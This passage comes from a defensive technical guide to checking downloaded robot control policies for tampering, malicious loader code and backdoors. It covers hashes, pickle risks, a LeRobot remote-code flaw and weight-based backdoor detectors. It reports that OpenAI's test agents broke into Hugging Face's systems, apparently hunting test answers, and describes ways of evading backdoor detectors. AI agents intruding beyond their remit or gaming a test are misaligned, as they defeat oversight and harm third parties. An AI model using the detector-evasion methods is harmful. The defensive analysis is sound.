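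For ordinary software, a buyer can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare the result byte for byte with the file they received. This rarely works for a large neural network. Graphics cards add numbers in varying orders, so rounding differs slightly, and these differences grow during training. Two untampered runs on the same data usually end with different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had changed the policy.

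The two main formats for a bill of materials are SPDX, which added dedicated sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, and CycloneDX, which has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. Software can read both, so if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a firm with many robots can search for every policy that lists it. But the supplier fills in the entries, and a file that looks complete may leave out the training data. For example, the bill of materials that NVIDIA supplies with its packaged model-serving software lists the software libraries inside. A buyer can use it to find a vulnerable library, but not to find out who recorded the robot demonstrations.

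### The manufacturer's manifest

Suppose the manufacturer's policy resembles OpenVLA, comes from a public host and has no signature. A short manifest might look like this:

| Entry | What the manufacturer records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Repository, full commit identifier, SHA-256 of each file | Verified as matching the commit |
| Configuration, statistics and processor | SHA-256 of each file | Verified as matching the commit |
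| Publisher | Account name | Claimed |
| Language model and image encoders | Names and versions on the model card | Claimed, but testable from the weights |
| Robot training data | The publisher's list of datasets | Claimed |
| Data used to train the language model and encoders | Nothing | Unknown |
| Original training run | Link to the public code | Claimed |
| 300 packing demonstrations | SHA-256, date and operator of each recording | Verified as unchanged since recording |
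| Fine-tuning | Hashes of the inputs, script and resulting adapter | Verified by the manufacturer |
| Compressed file on the robot | Hashes of the input, conversion script and output | Verified by the manufacturer |

Compression changes nearly every byte, so the publisher's hashes and signature no longer apply to the file the robot runs. The records in the last two rows make up for this by linking each step's output to the next step's input. If the hash of the fine-tuned policy matches the hash of the file that went into compression, nobody swapped the file in between. The manufacturer can sign these records itself. If it hires a contractor for the fine-tuning, the fine-tuning row is only the contractor's claim.

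Most of the verified rows describe the manufacturer's own work, while the rows where an outsider could most easily have planted a backdoor are marked claimed or unknown. Even the row for the packing demonstrations shows only that nobody changed the recordings afterwards, so it wouldn't reveal whether an operator had deliberately recorded a bad demonstration.

It's better to write "unknown" than to leave a row out, because the buyer learns more. Another card, *GR00T N1.7*, for a policy fine-tuned to control a two-armed robot, lists the number of test trajectories as unknown. It also lists as unconfirmed whether the evaluation normalised the data in the same way as the comparison model's did, because the relevant code is in a private repository.

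### Testing a claimed ancestor

The manifest marks the language model and encoders as testable because a model's weights usually keep traces of the model it started from. Publishers often state which model that was. The metadata in NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7*, for instance, lists GR00T-N1.7-3B as the base model and names a dataset. An uploader types in this metadata, so a buyer may want to check it against the weights.

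A policy is easiest to check when its publisher says that part of the network stayed frozen during fine-tuning. The card for the two-armed robot lists the language model and vision encoder as frozen. Those weights should then be identical to the base model's if both files use the same numerical precision. The buyer can hash each block of weights separately and compare the hashes with those of the base model. A difference in a supposedly frozen block needs an explanation, though the cause may be a harmless conversion of the weights.

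OpenVLA's developers retrained the whole network, so its weights won't match exactly. A buyer can instead take the same block from both models, write each as a long list of numbers, w and w′, and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (|w| × |w′|)

After moderate fine-tuning, the similarity score usually stays close to 1. For two unrelated lists of random numbers, it would be about 1/√d, where d is the length of each list. One of Llama 2's square blocks has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, so the score would be roughly 0.0002. Real weights aren't perfectly random, but the gap is so large that a simple test is often enough to tell related weights from unrelated ones.

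Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves an even clearer pattern. The most common method, low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices, B × A, to each block W. With a rank of 32, the difference between the old and new block can have at most 32 independent directions of change, apart from rounding. If a contractor says it used this method and the difference has thousands, it also changed the block in some other way. A contractor could still plant a backdoor using only those 32 directions.

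An uploader who wants to hide a model's ancestry can reorder the units inside the network, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but defeats a simple comparison of weights. More elaborate tests allow for reordering, but researchers have developed them mostly for language models and tested them less on robot policies. Even a policy derived from a clean base model may have acquired a backdoor later.

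### Robot data from many contributors

Publishers differ widely in how much of their training data a buyer can trace. OpenVLA's makers published their list of datasets and the weight they gave each one. Physical Intelligence released weights for π0 but trained it largely on its own robot recordings, which it has not released. SmolVLA's makers pretrained it on datasets that members of the LeRobot community uploaded to Hugging Face. A buyer can inspect those recordings, but many different people made them.

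GR00T uses community data too. NVIDIA trained one version, GR00T-H, on 601.5 hours from Open-H-Embodiment, which NVIDIA's *GR00T H* describes as a community-driven effort. At DropVLA's lowest poisoning rate, 0.31%, an attacker would need to supply a little under two hours of that data, which a single contributor could easily do. This is only a rough estimate, because the DropVLA experiments used a far smaller, simulated dataset.

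Whoever converts a dataset to another format can also change its contents. NVIDIA's model card for one GR00T N1.7 version lists as training data a community group's conversion of BridgeData V2, an existing robot dataset, into the LeRobot format. Hashes of the original files can't be used to verify the converted ones. A buyer who has both versions can repeat the conversion and compare the recordings, or at least check a sample of the actions and instructions. A dataset's hash then identifies the version used for training, but somebody still has to inspect the recordings to find out whether any are poisoned.

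### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

These checks became more pressing in July 2026, when a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the attack ran from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI publicly said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test.

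Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company had verified its own software packages and container images as clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications), it gave the weaker assurance that it had found no evidence of tampering. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

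Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In the summary reproduced by Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. So there is no public sign that anyone altered a robot policy's weights, and the agents had no obvious reason to.

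The agents' access extended beyond five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that they also obtained write permissions and reached a small set of source-code repositories, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. The post warns that this finding does not prove that nobody had write access. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents found exposed user credentials with write access to the platform. An intruder with such a credential can replace a model through the owner's account, and the change looks like an ordinary update.

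A manufacturer that had recorded SHA-256 hashes before 9 July could download the same commit again and check its policy without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. A manufacturer could also check the policy independently if the publisher had signed it with a key kept outside Hugging Face. A manufacturer that first downloaded the policy in August, with no signature and no older copy to compare, would have to rely on the investigation.

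## Can the files be loaded without running an attacker's code?

A policy's files can harm a firm before the robot moves. Some model files contain instructions that run when a computer opens the file. An attacker can use these instructions to steal passwords or take over the machine, even if the file has a valid signature.

Searching for malicious code won't find a backdoor in the weights. If a training provider used the BadVLA method and saved the resulting weights as plain numbers, a malware scanner would correctly report that the file contains no code. Conversely, a file that installs malware when opened may contain a policy with no backdoor.

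When a checkpoint comes with its own Python files, those files can also contain a behavioural backdoor. An attacker could add a few lines that open the gripper whenever the instruction contains the word "carefully", and the robot would behave much like one whose policy was poisoned with DropVLA. A reviewer could find those lines by reading the code.

### Pickle and safetensors

Python programs often save data with pickle, a tool in the standard library. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of them call a Python function with arguments stored in the file. A normal file might call a function that rebuilds a table of numbers, but an attacker can create a file that calls a function that runs operating-system commands. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* compares pickle's loader to an interpreter for a small programming language with access to everything Python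 can do. Inspecting the object after loading it is too late, because the function has already run.

PyTorch, the software behind most robot policies, has traditionally saved checkpoints as pickle data, usually in files ending in .pt, .pth, .ckpt or .bin. Since version 2.6 (January 2025), it has by default opened them in a restricted mode that accepts only approved functions. In versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even in that mode. This matters for robots because research code often requires an old version, such as PyTorch 2.2 for OpenVLA's published code.

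The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed as a replacement, has no instruction for calling a function. A file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions, and may include some text notes. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader can check each entry with simple arithmetic:

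end − start = number of weights × bytes per weight

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, saves trained policies in the safetensors format. In this format, a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at two bytes each must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. A bug in the loader could still cause trouble, but the loader does far less than pickle's.

### Custom code brings the risk back

Weights can't run without a program that defines the network's layers. For many models, that program is part of an established library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. For others, the publisher puts Python files in the model's repository, and the configuration file names the class to load from them. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. Many users set it because the model won't load otherwise, and the safetensors format then gives no protection against the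 publisher's code.

The configuration file can also point to Python files in a different repository. That code may change even if a firm has pinned the model's commit, so the firm needs to pin the code's commit separately.

The common robot policies differ a good deal in how much they expose the user:

| Policy | Common way to load it | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Transformers | Python files in the checkpoint's repository |
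| SpatialVLA | Transformers | Python files in the checkpoint's repository |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence's openpi package, or LeRobot | The installed package |
| SmolVLA | LeRobot | The installed package |
| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA's package, or LeRobot 0.6.0 | The installed package and a separately downloaded vision-language model |
| Diffusion Policy, original release | Its developers' research code | A pickled checkpoint, which also names the class to run |
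| ACT, original release | Its developers' research code | Pickled weights and pickled normalisation statistics |

ACT stores its statistics in a pickle file, so an attacker's code could still run when the robot loads that file, even if the weights have been converted to safetensors. LeRobot's own versions of ACT and Diffusion Policy don't use the original files.

With an installed package, every user runs the same published code, and an uploader can't substitute another version. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) lists several newly supported policies, including GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI. The same release lets developers distribute a policy as a plugin without review by the LeRobot team. A plugin is Python code with the same access to the computer as any other program, so a buyer should treat it like remote code, even if the weights come as safetensors.

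### What file scanners catch and miss

A pickle scanner lists the functions a file would call, without running the file. Picklescan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, compares the list with known dangerous functions, such as those that run system commands. A stricter scanner accepts only functions known to be harmless. This catches more attacks, but it also rejects safe files that use an unusual function.

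Protect AI, a security firm that scans models for Hugging Face, announced in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or just under 4% if each model is one repository. These issues aren't necessarily attacks, because a harmless model can contain a function that looks suspicious. The figures also don't show how common such files are among robot policies.

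Scanners have missed malicious files. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan hadn't flagged. The attacker had put the harmful instructions at the start of a pickle file and left the rest broken. Python runs the instructions in order, so the attack ran before the loader reached the broken part, while Picklescan failed on the broken file. Later that year, JFrog, another security firm, reported three more ways around Picklescan. In one, an error in the archive's checksum stopped the scanner, but PyTorch loaded the file anyway. Picklescan's developers have fixed these problems.

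A list of dangerous functions is also bound to be incomplete. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a study of attacks on pickle scanners, found 133 functions in ordinary libraries that an attacker could misuse. Even the best scanner in the study missed 89% of them. The researchers were looking for gaps, so a scanner would probably do better against the attacks people usually upload. Still, a clean scan is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe, and choosing safetensors avoids the problem more reliably.

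Custom Python files are harder to scan than pickle files. Legitimate model code also opens files, imports other packages and sometimes downloads things, so a scanner can't just flag those actions.

### The LeRobot vulnerability

Safe model files don't protect a robot if the software around them uses pickle, as a flaw in LeRobot showed in 2026. LeRobot can split a policy's work between two programs. The policy server runs the network on a computer with a powerful graphics card, and the robot client sends it camera images and receives chunks of actions. The robot can carry out one chunk while the server computes the next. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* reports that this roughly halved the time SmolVLA took to complete a task, with a similar success rate.

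The two programs exchanged pickled messages over a network connection without a login or encryption. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists CVE-2026-25874 as affecting LeRobot versions through 0.5.1. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run commands on it by sending a malicious message. The server checked that the message contained a valid policy configuration, but only after unpickling it.

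The flaw also exposes the robot client, which unpickles the actions the server sends. SecureLayer7 warns that a malicious or hijacked server can therefore run code on every robot computer that connects to it. Such an attacker can send the arm any movement the controller accepts, without planting anything in the policy.

Storing the weights as safetensors did not protect against this flaw, because the attacker did not need to use the model files. Valentin Lobstein, the VulnCheck researcher credited with finding the flaw, told The Hacker News it was ironic that Hugging Face had created safetensors because pickle was dangerous, yet unpickled data from the network in its own robotics library. The code also contained comments that made a security tool ignore the problem.

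MITRE's record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) also gives 9.8 on the older version 3 scale. The 9.3 reflects how easy the attack is and how completely it compromises the computer running LeRobot. That score is calculated with no effect on other systems and with the optional human safety field undefined, so it doesn't measure the harm a hijacked arm could do to someone beside it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in April 2026 that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it, but did not list the flaw as actively exploited.

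A researcher using the name chenpinji reported the problem to the LeRobot team in December 2025, and the team acknowledged the risk in January. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, explained that secure deployment hadn't been a strong focus because LeRobot had been "primarily a research and prototyping tool". That fairly describes its origins, but people were already connecting it to real robots. An earlier report of this kind, GCVE's *GHSA-472G-659M-76XF* (2025), describes missing authentication in another LeRobot component, through version 0.3.3, which an attacker could exploit from the local network.

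The flaw was still unpatched when The Hacker News reported on it, and the team planned to fix it in version 0.6.0. That version came out on 7 July 2026, but whether it contains the fix is unconfirmed. Hugging Face's announcement refers to hundreds of bug fixes and to fuller release notes, but doesn't mention the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version and gives no fixed version. OSV revised the entry nine days after the release, but generates it from the official record, which MITRE last updated in June. So although the entry doesn't list 0.6.0 as affected, that doesn't prove the version is safe.

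A firm can check whether its own installation has the flaw by reading the code. SecureLayer7 describes a proposed fix that removes pickle from both programs and adds a file, safe_serialization.py, which handles messages as safetensors and JSON, a plain text format. If the installed server or client still calls pickle.loads on data from the network, the firm should assume the flaw is present.

Even with pickle removed, an intruder on the network could probably make the policy server load a different policy, perhaps one with a backdoor. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* explains that the server starts without a policy and the client tells it which checkpoint to load, and SecureLayer7's account of the fix mentions no login. Hashing the approved checkpoint wouldn't prevent such a swap unless the server also refused to load any other checkpoint.

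LeRobot users who ran the commands in Hugging Face's guide unchanged were not exposed to the network, because those commands make the server listen at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. Users become exposed when they change this address to put the server and the robot on separate machines, which is the main reason to use the feature with a large policy. The guide's commands include no setting for a login or encryption, so the firm has to protect the connection itself.

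### A loading procedure

The manufacturer with the OpenVLA-like policy can avoid most of these problems by never opening the original download on a computer that matters:

1. Download the files at the recorded commit without loading the model. Also fetch any base model or Python code that the configuration file points to, since the next machine will be offline.
2. Copy everything to an isolated machine that has no network connection, passwords or link to the robot, and that the firm can erase afterwards. A separate physical computer is safest. A container shares the core of its operating system with the host, so it gives weaker protection.
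3. List the file types and scan them. If the publisher offers both pickle and safetensors versions of the weights, delete the pickle version.
4. Read the custom Python code, paying attention to network access, system commands, and any condition that changes the robot's actions. Keep the reviewed copy in the firm's own code repository and load the model from there, with trust_remote_code off.
5. Convert any remaining pickle weights to safetensors, using a current version of PyTorch in restricted mode. Save normalisation statistics as JSON. If a file won't load in restricted mode, find out which function it needs before allowing anything.
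6. Run a fixed set of recorded images and instructions through the policy before and after the conversion. A change of file format alone shouldn't alter the weights, so any difference beyond ordinary rounding in the calculations needs an explanation.
7. Transfer only the converted weights, the JSON files and the reviewed code to the robot's computer, and record their hashes. Set the software there to work offline so that it can't fetch a newer version.

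Conversion doesn't need a graphics card. A policy of this size takes up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits in the memory of an ordinary workstation.

If malicious code ran on the isolated machine, it could have altered the weights during conversion. The safetensors file would still be safe to open, but it might no longer contain the policy the publisher uploaded. The manufacturer can check this by repeating the conversion on a second, freshly installed machine and comparing the hashes of each block of weights. Conversion would not remove a backdoor that was already in the weights, because it copies the numbers exactly.

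The simplest arrangement on the factory floor is to run the policy on the robot's own computer, with no policy server on the network. If the policy needs a separate machine, the manufacturer can put the two machines on their own private network and use an encrypted connection that requires each to prove its identity. It should also restrict the server to the approved checkpoint and run it under an account with few privileges, to limit what an intruder could do through another flaw like LeRobot's.

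## Can a backdoor be seen in the weights themselves?

A backdoor must be stored somewhere in a policy's weights, and several screening methods can sometimes detect it there without running the robot. This static screening is usually quick, can't hurt anyone and doesn't require the tester to guess the trigger. But nobody can tell what a single weight does by looking at it, so every method needs a reference for what normal weights look like. A defender can get this reference from a collection of other models, from the model the suspect policy was fine-tuned from, or from the rest of the suspect's own weights.

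### Learning from models with known backdoors

A defender who owns many models, some clean and some backdoored, can train a small classifier to tell them apart. Reese and colleagues describe several versions that teams built for the TrojAI programme. Most of them reduce each model to a list of summary numbers. For a block of weights A with N entries a_ij and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, these include:

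mean = (1/N) Σ a_ij

Frobenius norm = ‖A‖ = √(Σ a_ij²) = √(Σ σ_k²)

stable rank = ‖A‖² / σ₁²

The singular values measure how strongly the block stretches its input along separate directions. The stable rank is close to 1 when one direction dominates and higher when many have similar strength, so a backdoor that added one strong direction to a block would lower its stable rank. A classifier, such as a random forest, takes the summary numbers for all the blocks and learns which combinations tend to accompany a backdoor.

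Another version applies logistic regression to the weights themselves:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·T + b))

T is the list of the model's weights, c holds one learned coefficient per weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. A model has far more weights than the defender has models, so the team kept only the 1,000 weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones.

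Neuron order complicates comparisons here, as it does in ancestry tests, because weights at the same position in two models may serve different functions. One remedy is to sort each block's weights by value before comparing them. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Sorting made detection worse on three sets of models that had started from pretrained weights, probably because their neurons were still in matching order and sorting disrupted it. A fine-tuned robot policy is more like those models than the digit classifiers.

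TrojAI's weight classifiers did well on some tasks and little better than chance on others, and they tended to do worse on larger models. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so adding a backdoor requires changes that stand out, whereas in a large network with an easy task, the backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes. A policy with 7 billion weights that only has to pack boxes probably has plenty of spare capacity.

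Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, avoid much of this problem by examining only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer computes a score for each class i:

z_i = w_i · f + b_i

Here f is the list of values that the rest of the network computes from the image, w_i holds the class's weights and b_i is a constant. The network assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class t only if z_t is the highest score. Training can bring this about by enlarging w_t, turning it towards the values the trigger produces, or raising b_t, and the mix of these changes depends on the network and the trigger. The DFBScanner tool therefore calculates up to 62 indicators for each class, such as the average of its weights and the length of w_i. It compares the pattern of these indicators across classes with the average pattern in clean models.

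The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 97.17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, measured on a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was almost the same (97.22%), but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.19% (16 clean models wrongly flagged, compared with 2 in the subset).

A scan takes about a millisecond, but Yu and colleagues first had to choose the indicators and thresholds using another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. The best version had separate settings for each combination of dataset and network design. When they ran the tool without a preset threshold on collections of clean models with a few backdoored ones mixed in, it still detected nearly all of the backdoored ones. This approach could suit a model host with many similar models to compare, but a firm with one downloaded policy has no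 such collection.

An attacker who knows about the tool can take the last layer from a clean model and freeze it while training the backdoor into the rest of the network. This cut the detection rate to 11.7% on a set of small photographs and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered attack success by 8 to 9 points and normal accuracy by 2 to 3 points, which many attackers would probably accept.

### Comparing a model with its base

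A defender who has the base model can subtract its weights W₀ from the suspect's weights W, one block at a time:

ΔW = W − W₀

The Frobenius norm of ΔW measures how much the block changed, and the singular values of ΔW show whether the change is spread out or concentrated. If σ₁² / Σ σ_k² is close to 1, nearly all of the change lies along one direction. A backdoor could produce this pattern because it ties one trigger to one payload, but so could benign fine-tuning on a narrow task.

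Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses weight differences to look for the trigger itself in small language models. The defender needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as the reference:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token k in its vocabulary, after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the average vector x_k that reaches each early layer.
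2. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW, and calculate s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖. This measures how differently the two models treat that token.
3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes to find the usual mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) for each token.
4. Calculate z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k), take each token's highest value across the early layers, and report the token that comes out on top.

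The method never runs the suspect model. The third step is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. When Khilar ranked tokens by s(k) alone, the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In a small test, the method found the trigger in all three models with the third step and in none without it.

In the main experiment, the backdoored models agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The phrase appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar fixed the formula before creating the test phrases. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which each have fewer than 400 million weights.

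The same scores can serve as an alarm that goes off if the suspect's highest z exceeds any seen in held-out clean models. At first, a change in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, could cause false alarms. The alarm flagged two of six clean models that Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models before comparing them. After that, the alarm flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even with a true rate of 10%, there would be no false alarms among six models about half the time.

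Attackers who know the method can defeat it. One attack leaves the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and fills them with random noise of a normal size. The method then failed to name the trigger in all eight models, and the backdoor still worked every time. In another, the attacker adds the defender's formula to the training loss as a penalty:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖ΔW x_trigger‖²

In this formula, ΔW is the change from the base model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method failed on both triggers at every strength tried, and the penalty didn't reduce attack success or normal accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer of each penalised model, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

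The method also finds only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A firm therefore couldn't repair a policy by resetting the layers the method flagged.

Khilar's models all have at most half a billion weights, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites a different detector, for poisoned adapters, whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, the size of OpenVLA.

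### Looking for marks of direct editing

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little. Someone who edits a finished model by hand, or with a short search procedure, tends to change a few weights a lot. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, checks for this by measuring how far each row of a weight block has moved from the base:

r_i = ‖row i of ΔW‖

z_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

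A row is flagged if its score, z_i, is above 3. In one test, Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, by changing about 0.0002% of them. The edited model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on all eight ordinary prompts, so a quick comparison of behaviour would have missed the backdoor. The largest row score was 226.

Clean fine-tuning can also set off this check. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and the check flagged all of them. The highest row score was 20.4 for the model with a directly edited backdoor, 14.6 for the one with a backdoor from poisoned data, and 14.1 for the one with clean fine-tuning. The check may be good at finding crude edits, but the last two scores are too close to suggest that it can distinguish poisoned fine-tuning from clean fine-tuning.

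Tanveer's full scanner, Neural Sentinel, also runs the suspect model, feeding it rare tokens and checking whether it writes something dangerous, such as a request to run a program. The paper's 18 checkpoints are the models in which Tanveer tried to plant backdoors. The scanner's main test used a separate set of 22 models and gave these verdicts:

| True state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
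|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The top verdict looks useful, since no clean model received it. "Suspicious" means very little, because every clean model received that verdict. Tanveer therefore claims that the scanner helps with triage (deciding what to investigate), but doesn't claim that it can clear a model for use. The top verdict's result still calls for caution, because Tanveer refined the rules on these same models. It is also weak evidence that backdoors can be seen in weights, since a model could receive the top verdict only because of its output, however odd its weights were.

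Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, report a detector that needs nothing but the checkpoint. It looks for edits to dormant neurons, which are neurons that hardly affect a language model's normal output. A neuron n in the edited part of the network adds this to the network's running calculation:

silu(g_n · h) × (u_n · h) × d_n

Here h is the incoming vector, and g_n, u_n and d_n are the neuron's three lists of weights. The function silu gives nearly zero for strongly negative numbers. The attacker sets g_n so that the neuron outputs almost nothing on ordinary text but activates on the trigger, and sets d_n so that the active neuron pushes the model towards one token of the payload. Seven such neurons, out of more than 12,000 in the layer, were enough to make a model with 8 billion weights write a malicious command.

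An AI agent built the detector, which needs no reference model and flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. This is encouraging for a firm that doesn't have a trusted base model, but the result applies to one family of edits. A backdoor from poisoned demonstrations wouldn't have to use a handful of dormant neurons, as these edits do. When a supplier names a base model, Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the checkpoint with it.

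The description of the attack suggests one check that a defender could try without a base model. Each output token also has its own list of weights, v_k, in the network's last layer. The defender can calculate the cosine similarity between each neuron's d_n and every v_k, and look for neurons with unusually high similarity to a single token. Some neurons in models without a backdoor may show this too, so the defender would need to know how common they are.

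Bit flips are another form of direct editing, and FlipVLA uses them against robot policies. How visible they are depends on which bits are flipped. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, which a check of the largest value would reveal. Flipping the lowest exponent bit only doubles or halves the weight, so it would usually stay within the normal range. In a test by Yu and colleagues, DFBScanner caught all 40 bit-flip backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 20 clean models. Those attacks changed the last layer of an image classifier, which is the layer DFBScanner checks.

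The methods differ a great deal in what the defender needs:

| Method | Models tested | What the defender needs | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight classifiers, Reese and colleagues | Image, text and malware models; small simulated agents | Often 100–300 labelled models per task | Varies widely by task | Large models; unfamiliar designs |
| DFBScanner, Yu and colleagues | Image classifiers | About 1,000 labelled models | 97.2% detected, 4.2% false alarms | Freezing the last layer |
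| Trigger trace, Khilar | Language models up to 0.5 billion weights | Base model and about six clean fine-tunes | Trigger token found in 14 of 14 | Training against the formula |
| Row check, Tanveer | Language models | Base model | Flagged two backdoored models and one honest one | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Edit detector, Zeng and colleagues | Language models | The checkpoint | 91.4% detected, 9.7% false alarms | Looks for one family of edits |

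### What changes for a robot policy

None of these results comes from a VLA. The closest come from TrojAI, where weight classifiers did well on simulated agents, but those agents moved around simple game worlds and had networks that were tiny compared with OpenVLA.

A firm that wants to compare a VLA with its base must first decide which base to use. The manufacturer with the packing robot could compare its fine-tuned policy with the one it downloaded. Suppose the download consists of clean weights C plus a backdoor B, and the firm's fine-tuning adds F. The comparison gives

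(C + B + F) − (C + B) = F

so a backdoor in the download cancels out. This comparison can expose only what happened during fine-tuning, which is useful if the firm hired a contractor for that step.

To look for B, the firm has to compare the downloaded policy with the original language model and image encoders it was built from. For OpenVLA, that difference includes the effects of all its robot training, which changes the whole network even without a backdoor. Tanveer's check flagged a benign fine-tune after three passes through 1,299 examples, a tiny fraction of that training. It would very likely flag something in OpenVLA too, so the firm would learn little from the result.

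Some parts of a policy have no base weights to subtract. π0's developers, for example, trained its action expert from scratch. To screen it, the firm would need other clean action experts for comparison or a check that works on a checkpoint alone.

Comparable clean models are scarce as well, and making them can take a lot of compute. Making the six clean fine-tunes of OpenVLA for Khilar's method would take 60 to 90 GPU-hours if the firm used adapters. A firm checking a contractor could afford that, but it could then also do the contractor's job itself. Pretraining six clean versions of OpenVLA would take about 129,000 GPU-hours. Making a labelled set of 200 adapters, half of them backdoored, would take 2,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours. A large laboratory or an industry group could pay for that set and share the resulting detector, but the detector would be trained only on the attacks its makers had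 thought to include.

Clean robot policies may also differ from each other more than Khilar's language models did. Developers fine-tune them on different robot arms, with different learning rates, and sometimes with adapters instead of full training. Khilar's rescaling corrects for the overall size of the changes, but it may not help when backdoor-free training changes different parts of the network in different policies.

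A backdoor can also sit in a part of the policy that the screen doesn't examine. BadVLA plants its backdoor in the image-processing part, so a scan of the last layer would examine only weights trained on clean data, much as in the frozen-layer attack on DFBScanner. *Inject Once Survive Later* describes a backdoor in parts that fine-tuning barely changes, so comparing the policy before and after fine-tuning would show almost nothing there.

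Khilar's method can test every token in the vocabulary, so it is a plausible way to look for a trigger word such as "carefully" in OpenVLA's language model. No such list exists for objects. A defender could photograph a few thousand common objects, convert the pictures into vectors with a trusted image encoder and use these in place of x_k, but this method would be new and untested, and it would miss any object outside the collection. Looking for a trigger in the arm's starting pose would require a similar list of joint positions.

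Whether DFBScanner's approach works on a robot policy depends on the policy's architecture and the backdoor's payload. Each of OpenVLA's movement tokens has its own weights in the last layer, so a defender can at least calculate DFBScanner's indicators. This isn't possible for π0's action expert, which has no classes to compare. DropVLA's payload, opening the gripper, comes closest to having a single target class. GoBA's payload, picking up the wrong object, uses the same range of movement tokens as any other task, so no token necessarily stands out.

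The manufacturer can still do some of this with little effort by comparing the downloaded language model and encoders with their originals, row by row, and looking for a few rows that changed far more than their neighbours. It should do this before compressing the policy, because Reese and colleagues warn that compression can hide or imitate the patterns used in screening. An extreme outlier would be a good reason to test the policy more thoroughly or ask the supplier for an explanation, but finding none would rule out only a crude edit.

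### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

Better methods might overcome some of these problems, but cryptographers have proved that no practical detector could find certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives two main results, one for auditors who can only run the model and one for auditors who can also read its weights.

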